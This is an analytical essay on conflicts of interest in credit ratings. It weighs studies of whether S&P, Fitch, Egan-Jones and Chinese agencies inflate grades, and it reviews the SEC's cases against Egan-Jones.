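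Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to judge these bonds. He also blames issuers' fees, which he thinks had for decades allowed S&P to prosper without being good at credit analysis. If he is right, the fees harmed the ratings by reducing S&P's effort and ability, and removing them would not repair the ratings for years, if at all. Lucas was an analyst at UBS until 2008 and worked at Moody's before and after, so he is judging a former competitor partly by forecasts he helped write.

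The argument is good evidence that removing fees doesn't quickly make ratings accurate, but weaker evidence that fees hadn't caused the errors, because S&P had given most of these grades during the boom. By 2008 its analysts had to decide whether to withdraw them, and they had reasons to hesitate that were unrelated to new business. Each deep downgrade meant admitting that an earlier AAA had been badly wrong, which people are slow to do even when nothing is at stake. Here, investors were losing billions and looking for someone to sue.

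The banks that had arranged these bonds also still bought other ratings from S&P. Lucas rejects the objection that S&P might have feared a boycott. He argues that a bank that boycotted S&P would have had fewer agencies to offer its clients, and that the banks had given up on subprime anyway, or they wouldn't have let their own analysts publish such gloomy forecasts. This answers the fear of a boycott fairly well, but it deals less well with the banks and insurers that still owned the bonds, since a downgrade could require them to hold more capital. Lucas himself says that regulated investors dislike downgrades of what they own.

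S&P's record on subprime bonds could still help explain why it was slow to downgrade them, because some of the lenders and banks behind the bonds went out of business while others remained large clients. Researchers could compare bonds from the two groups whose underlying loans were performing equally badly. If S&P was equally slow to downgrade both groups' bonds, weak skill or embarrassment would explain the delay. If it was slower to downgrade the surviving clients' bonds, their fees probably influenced it.

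## What changes when an investor-paid agency starts covering a company

The arrival of Egan-Jones might reveal leniency that S&P shows to all its clients equally, which a comparison of important and unimportant clients can't detect. When Egan-Jones starts rating a company that S&P already rates, the company still pays S&P, but investors can now get a second opinion from an agency that doesn't depend on the company's fees. If S&P had been inflating the company's grade, it now runs a greater risk of looking foolish.

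### Companies covered at different dates

Egan-Jones began covering different companies at different times (staggered entry), so a researcher can compare a newly covered company with one that Egan-Jones will start covering later. In the invented figures below, responsiveness is the number of notches by which S&P lowers a company's grade when its probability of default rises by one percentage point.

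| | 2000–2001 | 2003–2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered from 2002 | 0.10 | 0.35 | +0.25 |
| Companies covered from 2006 | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |

S&P became a little more responsive even for companies Egan-Jones had not yet covered, perhaps because of criticism after Enron. Subtracting that change leaves an effect of 0.20. The second group provides another test in 2006.

This is a much better test than S&P's single switch in 1974. Egan-Jones began covering companies at many different dates, so a coincidence could explain the results only if it recurred at those dates and affected the newly covered companies each time. But because the newcomer is always Egan-Jones, the design can't show whether another investor-paid agency would have had the same effect.

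The comparison also gets harder towards the end of the period, when few uncovered companies remain. An ordinary regression then partly compares newly covered companies with companies whose coverage began years earlier. If S&P's ratings of the earlier group are still improving, the estimated effect is too small.

### How S&P's ratings changed

Xia (2014) used this design and found that the information quality of S&P's ratings improved once Egan-Jones began covering a company. According to the CFA Institute's 2014 summary, the data include about 12,000 observations from 588 companies that S&P already rated and that Egan-Jones began to cover between 1999 and 2011.

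Xia needed a measure of risk that didn't come from either agency, and took it from a model by the economist Robert Merton, which the firm KMV later developed. The model treats a company as heading for default if its assets are worth less than its debts when the debts fall due. The value of the assets and how much it fluctuates can be inferred from share prices. In a simple version, with assets V, debts B, expected growth μ and volatility σ, the one-year default probability is:

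probability = N(−[ln(V ÷ B) + μ − σ²/2] ÷ σ)

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance measured in standard deviations into a probability. A company with assets of $150 million, debts of $100 million, expected growth of 5% and volatility of 20% has a default probability of about 1.5%. If volatility rises to 30%, the probability rises to about 8.6% even though the company's debts haven't changed, and a responsive agency would lower the company's grade.

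The test can be written, in simplified form, as:

Rᵢₜ = αᵢ + τₜ − βDᵢₜ + λAᵢₜ − δ(Dᵢₜ × Aᵢₜ) + controls + error

R is S&P's grade for company i at time t, D is the default probability, and A is 1 once Egan-Jones covers the company. The constants α and τ account for permanent differences between companies and events that affect them all. S&P's responsiveness is β before coverage and β + δ afterwards. According to the CFA Institute's summary, S&P became three times more responsive, which would make δ about twice β.

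Responsiveness is different from inflation. If S&P had been adding half a notch to every grade and stopped when Egan-Jones arrived, λ would be −0.5 and δ would be zero. A positive δ means that S&P began to separate risky companies from safe ones more sharply, which it could do by being less generous to the risky ones or just by working harder.

Scoring ratings against share prices can also mislead. If S&P began to change its ratings quickly and reverse them often, as Egan-Jones does, it would score better on Xia's measure even if its downgrades included more false alarms. Counting S&P's reversals before and after Egan-Jones starts covering a company would help show whether this happened.

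Xia also measured how share prices moved in the three days around an S&P rating change. After Egan-Jones began covering a company, the company's share price fell further when S&P downgraded it. The change in the response to upgrades was not statistically significant. The result for downgrades is rather striking because Egan-Jones often changes its rating first. If S&P had only been repeating what Egan-Jones's subscribers already knew, its downgrades should have moved prices less than before.

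### Was S&P protecting its reputation?

Xia attributes the improvement to reputation. When only issuer-paid agencies rate a company and it defaults, S&P can say that nobody foresaw the default. That claim is harder to make if Egan-Jones had rated the company two notches below S&P for a year.

The best evidence for this explanation is that S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. If S&P had only been copying a well-informed rival, it would have copied the higher ratings too. Missing bad news also hurts a rating agency's reputation more than missing good news, because investors complain when they lose money.

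However, S&P might have had good reason to follow only the lower ratings. Badoer and colleagues found that Egan-Jones's rating added information to S&P's only when it was lower. An S&P analyst who understood this would ignore the higher ratings and study the lower ones, even without considering S&P's reputation. S&P's asymmetric response is therefore evidence against blind copying but not against learning from Egan-Jones.

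Companies' own behavior might also explain part of the improvement, because managers gain less from hiding a problem that an outside agency is likely to expose. In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, Li used the staggered timing of Egan-Jones's coverage to study what managers told the public. Once Egan-Jones covered a company, its managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news and unwound accounting choices that had inflated earnings.

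Li found a larger effect at companies whose managers had more reason to hide bad news, and where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings. If these companies began to publish their problems, S&P would have found it easier to rate them accurately, even if its attitude to clients hadn't changed at all. (Disclosure doesn't always move this way. Chi and Flynn (2019), in *The Impact of Credit Rating Information on Disclosure Quality*, argue that more accurate ratings can lead companies to disclose less well, because the ratings already tell investors much of what they want to know.)

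These responses affect whether investor-paid ratings are worth their cost. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) presents a model in which these ratings reduce welfare because they duplicate information that someone has already paid to produce. But a second rating has value beyond the information it contains if it leads the first agency to rate more honestly or the company to disclose more.

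### Egan-Jones chose whom to cover

Egan-Jones did not choose companies at random. Its subscribers presumably wanted ratings of companies they owned or were worried about, and investors worry more about a company when its prospects become less certain. S&P might have paid closer attention to such a company at that time even if Egan-Jones had not started covering it.

Bad timing of this kind could even make S&P look more responsive when it had not changed. The default probability in the regression is an estimate and contains errors, which make S&P's response look weaker than it is:

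measured responsiveness = true responsiveness × variance of true risk ÷ (variance of true risk + variance of error)

Suppose the variance of the error is 1. While a company is quiet, the variance of its true risk is 0.25, so the measured responsiveness is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or one fifth, of the true responsiveness. Egan-Jones starts covering the company when the company becomes less stable, and the variance of its true risk rises to 1. The measured responsiveness is now 1 ÷ 2, or half, of the true responsiveness. S&P appears to have become two and a half times as responsive, although it has not changed how it treats the company.

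Because Egan-Jones eventually covered all 588 companies in Xia's sample, the results can't come from permanent differences between companies it wanted to cover and companies it never did. The timing of coverage could still matter, though. Xia used three approaches to check that coverage caused the improvement. S&P also didn't respond when Egan-Jones's rating was higher than its own, which makes a general increase in S&P's attention a less likely explanation. But S&P may have been slow to revise its ratings. If Egan-Jones tended to begin coverage just after a company's prospects had worsened, its first rating would be below S&P's, and S&P would follow a few months later even without Egan-Jones's coverage.

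A researcher could check S&P's ratings in the year before Egan-Jones began coverage. If S&P had already become more responsive by then, we can't attribute the change to Egan-Jones. A researcher could also match each newly covered company with one that Egan-Jones covered only later, but that had the same S&P grade, the same default probability and the same recent change in that probability.

In Li's comparison with S&P, gaining S&P coverage was not associated with any change in what managers disclosed, so attention from just any rating agency doesn't seem to be enough to change disclosure. But companies usually get an S&P rating when they want to sell bonds, not when investors start to worry about them. The comparison would be cleaner if the two agencies had started covering companies for similar reasons.

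### When the newcomer was Fitch

Fitch's growth suggests that more competition produces worse ratings, although many politicians and regulators hoped after Enron that it would produce better ones. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed as Fitch, which also charges issuers, gained market share. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

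Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in an industry group that includes airlines, trucking and pipelines. Becker and Milbourn asked whether the older agencies' ratings changed more where Fitch had gained more share.

When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, company ratings were 0.19 notches higher on average, equivalent to a full notch for about one company in five. By the same estimate, Fitch's gains would have raised ratings by about a third of a notch in real estate and hardly at all in the transport group. When the estimate included a separate constant for each company and controls for its accounts, the effect fell to the equivalent of a full notch for one company in nine. The effect was stronger for companies with more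 debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

Ratings also became less informative. In bond trades, the link between S&P's or Moody's ratings and yields was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was high (at the 75th percentile) than where it was low (at the 25th). In one version of the default test, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, and 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

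The rise in grades is too small to explain that last contrast by itself. If one company in five moves up a notch, only a small fraction of the junk-rated companies cross into investment grade. Either S&P also became worse at ranking companies, or the estimate is imprecise, which is quite possible because defaults followed only about 1% of the observations.

Becker and Milbourn's explanation also relies on reputation. An agency that rates honestly gives up some business today in return for profits later. If a new rival will take part of those later profits, the agency has less reason to be honest. Egan-Jones can embarrass S&P, but it doesn't threaten those profits in this way, because a company that dislikes its S&P rating can't use Egan-Jones's subscription service to buy a better public one.

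Fitch's choice of industries raises the same difficulty as Egan-Jones's choice of companies. Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown where borrowing was booming or profits were high, and found almost no relationship. They also predicted each industry's later Fitch share from its 1995 share alone, which later events couldn't have influenced. Rating shopping is an unlikely explanation because S&P and Moody's rate almost every corporate bond that Fitch rates, whether or not the issuer wants them to. Bonds that Fitch rated had slightly lower grades from the other two agencies.

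However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved industry effects. Becker and Milbourn had included a constant for each industry, which removes only differences between industries that stay the same over time. If an industry became safer in ways that its accounts didn't show, and Fitch happened to expand there, honest ratings would have risen along with Fitch's share.

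Other markets complicate the contrast between the two payment models. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021) found that S&P's and Moody's ratings of national governments from 2000 to 2016 were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS did, even though DBRS, like Fitch, charges issuers. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P entered a market where A.M. Best had been the only agency.

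Whether a newcomer can take the incumbent's clients may matter as much as who pays it. The two are hard to separate because investor-paid agencies don't compete for issuers' fees. The findings on Egan-Jones and Fitch also come from different designs, one comparing companies and the other comparing industries. It is therefore too simple to say that investor-paid newcomers improve ratings and issuer-paid newcomers worsen them.

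### China Bond Rating

China created a government-backed rating agency, China Bond Rating, in 2010, when the country's existing agencies all depended on issuers. The new agency charges investors but also provides ratings as a kind of public utility.

In *Information asymmetry and credit rating*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied the issuer-paid agencies' ratings from 2006 to 2015 and found that inflation decreased after China Bond Rating's entry. In a summary of the study, Stähr (2024) adds that the older agencies' announcements of rating changes became more informative, and that credibility was an important channel. Xia found similar results in the United States.

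Huang and Shen (2019), in *What role does the investor-paid rating agency play in China?*, found that the older agencies were more likely to downgrade a company, or less likely to upgrade it, when China Bond Rating also covered it. Differences between China Bond Rating's grades and those of the older agencies also helped explain bond yields, so investors seem to have considered the disagreement.

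China Bond Rating reportedly chooses a representative sample of companies at random, which would largely remove the concern about selection in the research on Egan-Jones. But some companies ask for its ratings, and those companies are not a random group. Huang and Shen compared requested and unrequested ratings and found that the older agencies' ratings improved in both cases. If the improvement had come only from confident companies volunteering for scrutiny, ratings of companies that never asked should not have improved.

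It is harder to tell what the older agencies were responding to. A low grade from Egan-Jones might embarrass S&P in front of investors, while one from a government-backed agency might also draw the attention of the officials who regulate everyone involved. The Chinese studies are good evidence that outside scrutiny changes issuer-paid ratings, but they can't show how much of the effect a purely private investor-paid agency would have had.

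China Bond Rating also did not stop Chinese grades from rising. *Blessing or Curse?* (2026) estimates that issuer-paid agencies' average ratings rose by 1.73 notches between 2006 and 2020, after allowing for changes in companies' finances. The companies that benefited went on to have lower profits and a higher risk of default. The rise is compatible with the studies of entry, which measure whether covered companies' ratings became less inflated than they would otherwise have been. Those ratings could still have risen even if coverage made the increase smaller.

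Caixin Global reported that by early 2025, about 96% of rated non-financial issuers had a grade of AA or better. It also reported a pilot that year in which China Cheng Xin, China Lianhe and Anrong planned to keep short summaries of their ratings free and charge investors for the full reports. Issuers would still pay too, so the pilot is more modest than the phrase "investor-pays" suggests. Charging investors gives the agencies a reason to write useful reports, but payment from issuers would still encourage them to give high grades.

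Who pays may not be the only problem. S&P relies mainly on issuers' fees, as its local rivals in China do, but Caixin's *Rating Industry Faces Widespread Bubble, Investor-Pays Model Under New Trial* (2025) reports that S&P's Chinese business spreads its grades much more widely than they do. This is only weak evidence, because S&P's clients in China may be unusual.

There is little sign so far that the pilot has changed the ratings. Caixin's *Why China's Rating Agencies Can't Stop Inflating Grades* (2026) describes Qingdao Shanghe, a company that borrows on behalf of a local government. It had been falling behind on short-term debts since early 2025, but it kept its AAA rating, and no Chinese agency issued a warning, until it defaulted on a loan of 100 million yuan (about $15 million). Its rating fell to AA+ in April 2026.

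### The gap after entry is too small

If Egan-Jones makes S&P more careful, then comparing the two agencies' ratings understates how much S&P inflated its ratings before Egan-Jones began covering the company. The comparison is possible only once both agencies rate the company, and by then S&P may already have become more careful.

Suppose a group of companies deserves an average grade of 12.0, and Egan-Jones is neutral and uses the same scale as S&P.

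| | Before Egan-Jones's coverage | After |
|---|---|---|
| Honest grade | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| S&P's grade | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Egan-Jones's grade | none | 12.0 |
| Measured gap | none | 0.2 |

A researcher who took the gap as a measure of inflation would report 0.2 notches, when companies without Egan-Jones's coverage were getting 0.6. The missing part can in principle be recovered from the staggered design. If S&P's grades for newly covered companies fell by 0.4 relative to those for companies not yet covered, then:

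original inflation = remaining gap + fall at entry = 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6

This works only if the fall came from discipline. If S&P had instead learned bad news from Egan-Jones or from the companies' own disclosures, its earlier grades were mistaken but not inflated. S&P must also not have changed how it treated the companies Egan-Jones didn't yet cover. Suppose 0.1 of the fall happened at all companies, because S&P knew that Egan-Jones might cover any of them next. The comparison would then show a fall of only 0.3, and the researcher would estimate the original inflation at 0.5.

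Uneven discipline can also distort the tests based on clients' importance. Suppose S&P originally inflated every client's rating by 0.6 notches. After Egan-Jones arrives, S&P cuts this to 0.1 for clients that rarely issue bonds, but only to 0.4 for frequent issuers, whose fees it is more anxious to keep. Comparing the two groups now reveals 0.3 notches of extra leniency toward frequent issuers. Fees do cause this difference, but it is half the size of the original inflation, and the same comparison would have found no difference before Egan-Jones arrived.

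The same caution applies to Qin and Zhou's finding that S&P is stricter than Egan-Jones. They could compare the two agencies only on companies that both rated, and S&P may have been more lenient toward those companies before Egan-Jones started covering them. The effect of that coverage also may not last, since S&P has less to fear from a rival whose reputation has suffered, and Egan-Jones later ran into difficulties with its regulator.

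## Whether an investor-paid agency is a neutral benchmark

Researchers who measure S&P's leniency against Egan-Jones's grades assume that investors pay Egan-Jones to be accurate. Some investors want accuracy, but others would gain from a grade that is too high or too low. Egan-Jones's business has also changed since researchers collected most of their data, and the SEC has twice brought cases against the firm that involved conflicts of interest.

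### What different investors want from a rating

A fund deciding whether to buy a bond has the best reason to want an accurate grade. Suppose the bond pays 4 percentage points a year more than a government bond, and investors would lose 60% of their money if the company defaulted. At S&P's long-run default rate for B+, the expected loss is about 1.2 points a year, which leaves the fund 2.8 points as a reward for taking the risk. At the rate for B, the expected loss is about 3.2 points and the reward is only 0.8. If an agency graded this company B+ when it should have been B, the fund would expect a reward 2 points too high, and it might well cancel its subscription.

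Investors seem to get useful information from Egan-Jones. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric trading responses to credit rating announcements*, compared strategies for trading shares on rating news from 1999 to 2017. The best was to sell after bad news from Egan-Jones and buy after good news from issuer-paid agencies. With a one-month holding period, it beat the other strategies by up to 5 percentage points a year. Large investors tended to sell around Egan-Jones's downgrades but didn't respond to its upgrades, so they apparently value the firm mainly for its warnings.

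Once a fund owns the bond, its interests change. Say it holds $50 million of a bond whose price would fall 5% after a downgrade. The fund still wants to know whether the company is in trouble, preferably before anyone else does, but a public downgrade would cost it $2.5 million. A short seller, betting that the price will fall, would gain from the same downgrade. Both might pay for accurate private advice while hoping everyone else sees a misleading rating.

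An insurer may know exactly how risky a bond is and still want a higher grade, because American regulators use ratings to decide how much capital it must hold against losses. Fazeli gives the requirements that applied to corporate bonds in the period he studied:

| Grade | Capital required for $100 million of bonds |
|---|---|
| AAA to A- | $0.4 million |
| BBB+ to BBB- | $1.3 million |
| BB+ to BB- | $4.6 million |
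| B+ to B- | $10 million |
| CCC+ to CCC- | $23 million |
| CC and below | $30 million |

When agencies disagreed, regulators used the lower of two ratings, or the second lowest of three or more. Suppose Moody's rated a $100 million bond the equivalent of BB+ and S&P rated it BBB-. With only those two ratings, an insurer holding the bond needed $4.6 million of capital. If Egan-Jones then rated it BBB-, the second-lowest rating became BBB- and the requirement fell to $1.3 million. If Egan-Jones rated it B instead, the second-lowest rating was still BB+ and the requirement stayed at $4.6 million. Adding a third rating to a bond with two could lower the requirement but never raise it, so insurers had good reason to welcome a lenient third agency.

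Egan-Jones (2026) says that asset managers, insurers and banks rely on its work. Without knowing how much each group pays, a researcher can't predict whether subscribers' preferences would push the agency's ratings up or down on average.

### An experiment with clients' positions

In an experiment for their paper *Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, Tang, Peytcheva and Li tested whether knowing a client's position influences the person choosing the grade. They summarized the experiment in 2018 in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Graduate business students acted as rating analysts. Each received a credit rating model's output for two companies, one above investment grade and one below, and learned whether an important client of the agency owned the companies' securities or had bet against them.

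Students gave higher ratings when the client was an owner and lower ratings when it was a short seller. The bias was smaller when the researchers described the company's other investors as sophisticated. Both results held for the safer and the riskier company.

The researchers controlled which position each student heard about, so differences between the companies can't explain the result, which is an advantage over studies of actual ratings. But students have no professional reputation to lose or rating committee to persuade. The experiment also compared owners with short sellers, so it doesn't show how far either group's ratings were from what the students would have given with no client in mind.

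According to the blog summary, the SEC found in 2013 that Egan-Jones had falsely denied knowing whether its subscribers held long or short positions. At least three times, someone had told Sean Egan, the firm's founder and main analyst, about a client's position. Egan-Jones settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The summary doesn't report that any rating changed because of this information.

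If Egan-Jones pleased owners of some bonds and short sellers of others, the errors might largely cancel out over a big sample. They would add noise to comparisons with S&P without consistently favoring either agency. Pressure from insurers would be a more serious problem because it would always push ratings up.

### Better grades for higher-yielding bonds

Insurers that must stay within a rating category can still earn more by buying the bonds in it that pay the most interest. Those bonds are usually the riskiest in the category, so they are the ones an insurer would most like rated generously. Fazeli tested whether Egan-Jones rated such bonds generously, using ratings from the third quarter of 2013 to the third quarter of 2015.

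His main test covers 768 ratings of recently issued bonds from 89 companies. He sorted the bonds in each capital category into quarters by how much more they yielded than government bonds. He then estimated how a bond's quarter related to the category that Egan-Jones's rating would put it in, allowing for the company's size, debt, profits and other characteristics. The odds of a better category were about 2.8 times as high for bonds in the highest-yielding quarter as for those in the lowest. A bond in the lowest quarter with a 50% chance of a given category or better would have about a 74% chance in the highest.

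This is the opposite of what an accurate agency should do if high yields signal risk. But Egan-Jones may not be rewarding high yields. Two similar bonds could have the same yield but official ratings of A- and BBB+. The A- bond would then have a high yield for its category, and the BBB+ bond a low one. If Egan-Jones merely tended to agree with the official ratings, it would give the A- bond the better grade, which could look like a reward for high yield in the test.

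Moody's ratings provide a check, because they should show the same illusion. Fazeli found no statistically significant link between yield quarters and Moody's ratings, and the difference between the two agencies was significant (p = 0.037). In a larger comparison of about 12,500 ratings given after bonds were issued, the gap between the highest and lowest yield quarters again differed between the agencies in the same direction, but not significantly. Moody's was the stricter agency for the safer bonds in this sample.

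Fazeli's other check gave mixed results. If Egan-Jones were helping insurers, it should have been most generous to bonds just below a line where the capital requirement falls. It did seem more generous to bonds officially rated BBB+, one notch below the A range. But it was stricter on bonds rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, than on other bonds in the BB range. Moving up to investment grade lowered the capital requirement by $3.3 million per $100 million of bonds, compared with $0.9 million for moving up to the A range. Both rating differences were only weakly significant, and the BB sample came from 27 companies.

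Together, these tests give some reason to suspect that Egan-Jones favored high-yielding bonds, but they don't establish that insurers were the cause. If Fazeli is right, Egan-Jones should have been most generous to the bonds that its insurance clients owned, but he didn't have data on which subscribers held which bonds.

A benchmark rater with this bias could also make S&P seem to favor clients when it didn't. Suppose S&P treats all issuers alike, while Egan-Jones adds 0.2 notches to the ratings of companies that rarely issue bonds because their bonds pay more. Relative to Egan-Jones's ratings, S&P's would then be 0.2 notches higher for frequent issuers than for rare ones. In the interaction test, this gap would look like extra leniency by S&P toward its best customers. The Indian consulting study and the study of loan contracts avoid the problem because neither uses Egan-Jones as a benchmark.

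### What theory says about who should pay

In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, investors order too many ratings, even though those ratings are more accurate. An invented example shows why. A project costs $100 and has a 90% chance of returning $130 and a 10% chance of returning nothing. Competing lenders charge a repayment of about $111, which just covers their expected losses. A rating would catch every bad project but also reject one good project in five.

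With the rating, a lender would earn $11 on the 72% of projects that are good and pass, for an average gain of $8. The borrower and lender together would expect to gain $17 without the rating and $21.60 with it, an improvement of only $4.60. If the rating costs $6, the lender will buy it even though it leaves the two sides together worse off. The lender cares little about good projects that it wrongly rejects, because most of their profit would have gone to the borrower.

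Which way of paying for ratings is better for society therefore depends on how good people already think the projects are. The model also assumes that investors use the rating to decide whether to finance a project, so it doesn't cover an insurer seeking a lower capital requirement. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh discuss another model, by Opp, Opp and Harris, in which regulation based on ratings leads an agency to rate more companies highly. They also point out that Moody's was more generous than the investor-paid agency Rapid Ratings mainly on bonds just inside investment grade. If Moody's had rated these bonds more strictly, regulated investors couldn't have bought many of them.

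In Bongaerts's model, investor-paid ratings are also more accurate, but investors who don't buy them can still benefit from them. This free-riding helps prevent investor-paid agencies from taking over the market. A subscription agency may therefore stay small, and losing even one client can hurt it. Charging investors removes the issuer's direct influence but can leave the agency dependent on a few investors.

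### Did official status change Egan-Jones's ratings?

Egan-Jones registered as an NRSRO in December 2007, which allowed regulators to use its ratings. If official use makes an agency cautious or lenient, Egan-Jones's ratings should have changed after that date.

Bruno and colleagues found that Egan-Jones stayed quicker than Moody's and continued to treat good and bad news more evenly. They conclude that how an agency is paid affects its rating policy more than certification does. The claim about payment is less secure than the claim about certification, because Egan-Jones also kept its founder, methods and size, any of which could explain why its habits lasted.

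The study also doesn't rule out the favoritism that Fazeli suspected. If Egan-Jones had begun adding half a notch to every high-yielding bond, it could still have moved those grades up and down as promptly as before. Egan-Jones's website quotes an early version of the study from November 2011, so that version covered at most four years after the firm's registration. Insurers may have taken longer than that to start relying on the firm's grades.

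Fazeli has no Egan-Jones ratings from before the agency's registration, so he can't show that registration caused the pattern he found. Repeating his test on ratings from 2003 to 2007 would help. If Egan-Jones already favored high-yielding bonds when insurers couldn't use its ratings to reduce their required capital, capital rules would be a poor explanation for the pattern.

### The SEC's two settled cases

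The SEC's first case mainly concerned Egan-Jones's claims about its experience. In its 2008 application to rate asset-backed and government securities, the firm claimed 150 asset-backed ratings and 50 government ratings, issued continuously since 1995. According to the SEC's *Egan-Jones and Founder Sean Egan Agree to 18-Month Bars* (2013), the firm had issued no such ratings before it applied. The SEC also found violations of its rules on conflicts of interest and recordkeeping. Egan-Jones and Egan accepted a ban of at least 18 months on rating these securities as an NRSRO, without admitting or denying the findings.

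The recordkeeping violations matter for research because some of the historical ratings used in studies, including some used by Nguyen and colleagues, came from Egan-Jones itself. The old ratings aren't necessarily wrong, but comparing them with copies that subscribers saved at the time would be a useful check.

The second case is more directly about rating inflation. The SEC's *In the Matter of Egan-Jones Ratings Company and Sean Egan* (2022) describes a client that ordered a rating for a real estate deal in July 2019. Egan-Jones forgot to start it. The client complained, threatened to take its business elsewhere and demanded the rating by 5 p.m. on 31 July. Egan, who headed the ratings group and owned the firm, told a colleague he was worried about losing an important client, then called the client and promised the rating that day.

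A senior analyst on the rating committee abstained because the firm lacked information she considered essential. Egan-Jones replaced her, and four minutes later Egan and the new member approved a rating of BBB+. The client objected that a similar deal had recently received a rating two notches higher. Egan told the analyst on the deal to develop a new rating tool. In August the analyst again recommended BBB+, but Egan and a third committee member used the new tool to raise the rating to A-. The SEC found that the client had supplied no substantive information to support the increase.

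This sequence comes close to meeting the definition of rating inflation. The timing looks suspicious, and the SEC found that business considerations had influenced Egan, though the new tool may have been an improvement and the client's comparison with the earlier deal wasn't absurd. The increase also crossed a threshold in the table of capital requirements, but the order doesn't identify the client or indicate whether an insurer would hold the debt.

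Egan-Jones paid a $1.7 million penalty and Egan paid $300,000, again without admitting or denying the findings. The firm also agreed to keep Egan out of decisions on ratings and rating methods. The episode shows that a firm researchers classify as investor-paid could face the pressure they associate with issuer-paid agencies, though one case can't show how often this happened.

### The 10% rule

In the 2022 order, the SEC also found that Egan-Jones had broken the rule against rating a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's revenue the year before. When it adopted the rule in 2007, the SEC reasoned that an agency would find it hard to stay impartial toward a client whose departure would cost it so much revenue.

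Another client, which the order calls Client B, provided 13.9% of Egan-Jones's revenue in 2017. The firm recorded $538,000 of that revenue as refundable, exactly the amount that exceeded the 10% limit, but the SEC found no reasonable basis for expecting a refund. Egan-Jones issued at least 39 new ratings for the client between January and May 2018.

These figures imply that the firm earned about $14 million in 2017, so a client paying $1.4 million would have reached the limit. At an agency with revenue of $2 billion, the same client would supply less than a tenth of a percent. A small investor-paid agency can therefore depend on one client far more than a large issuer-paid agency does. The rule as worded also covers only ratings that a large client requests, so it misses a subscriber who never requests a particular rating.

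In late 2025, Egan-Jones asked for an exemption because an insurance company wanted many additional ratings by the end of the year, which would push Egan-Jones over the limit. The SEC refused in March 2026, noting that the firm had been subject to the rule since 2007 and had already settled a case about it. Egan-Jones had called the request unusual and unlikely to recur, which the SEC took as a sign that the rule wouldn't hinder the firm's ordinary business.

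The SEC had exempted Kroll and Morningstar from its client concentration limits, but those firms published their ratings and worked in a market with few possible clients. Its refusal to exempt Egan-Jones isn't a finding that the firm inflated its ratings. According to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026), Egan-Jones objected to the decision and attributed the problem to one client's unusually large order.

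### Private ratings for paying clients

Egan-Jones still sells subscriptions, but it now also rates private placements, debt that borrowers sell directly to a small group of investors. In an October announcement, Egan-Jones (2026) calls itself a market leader in these ratings. It produces them on request, using information from a third party, and typically sends the report only to the client.

The SEC quotes the firm's website as saying it serves banks, asset managers and other institutions that want to raise capital in private credit markets. A client raising capital wants a high grade for much the same reason an issuer does. Even an investor client has chosen the agency and the debt to be rated, and it may need a certain grade before it can buy.

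Privacy also weakens the usual defense against inflation, because outsiders can't challenge a rating they never see. The SEC raised this concern when it refused the exemption, saying the lack of transparency could increase the risk of undue influence.

*The Rating Reforms Needed to Tackle Private Credit's Vulnerabilities* (Segram, 2026) cites a Columbia Business School paper suggesting that privately rated bonds become impaired twice as often as public bonds with the same grade. This is worrying for private ratings in general, but it doesn't show that Egan-Jones in particular inflates its private ratings. The higher impairment rate may instead arise because agencies use a more lenient scale for private debt or lack information about the borrowers.

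### The latest application and the open allegations

Egan-Jones applied in October 2025 to regain its registration for asset-backed and government securities. The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Egan-Jones Ratings Company* (2026) questioned when the firm had begun issuing such ratings and whether its supporting statements from large investors were valid. It also questioned whether the firm had the money and management to produce ratings with integrity. Sean Egan replied with a letter defending the firm's resources, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026).

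The SEC declined the application on 12 August 2026. Egan responded that the firm had applied at clients' request and expected to be able to address any concerns. The firm's registrations for financial institutions, insurers and companies remain in force, so the decision doesn't affect the corporate ratings that researchers use.

Other claims remain unproven. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that SEC lawyers were examining whether the firm and some senior executives had let commercial interests improperly influence ratings.

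Michael Brawer, Egan-Jones's chief risk officer for more than four years, alleges that analysts came under pressure to change ratings to win clients. He sued in 2024, saying that the firm fired him for trying to raise concerns with regulators. Egan-Jones denies his allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Whistleblower Builds Private-Credit Rater of His Own* (2025). Brawer would have known the firm's workings well, but he is now building a competing agency, so he has a commercial interest in the dispute.

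### Which findings survive

The SEC's 2022 order shows that clients were ordering ratings from Egan-Jones by late 2016. Most of the academic evidence comes from earlier years, and much of it doesn't depend on Egan-Jones being neutral.

| Study | Years covered | Main use of Egan-Jones | Needs it to be neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver and colleagues | 1996–2002 | Comparing speed with Moody's | no |
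| Berwart and colleagues, 2013 version | 1997–2007 | Testing which agency leads | no |
| Xia | coverage beginning 1999–2011 | Testing how S&P responds to a rival | no |
| Strobl and Xia | no later than 2012 | Measuring S&P's leniency | yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1999–2017 | Testing how investors trade on ratings | no |
| Huang and Wang | frauds from 1999–2018 | Comparing warnings of fraud | no |

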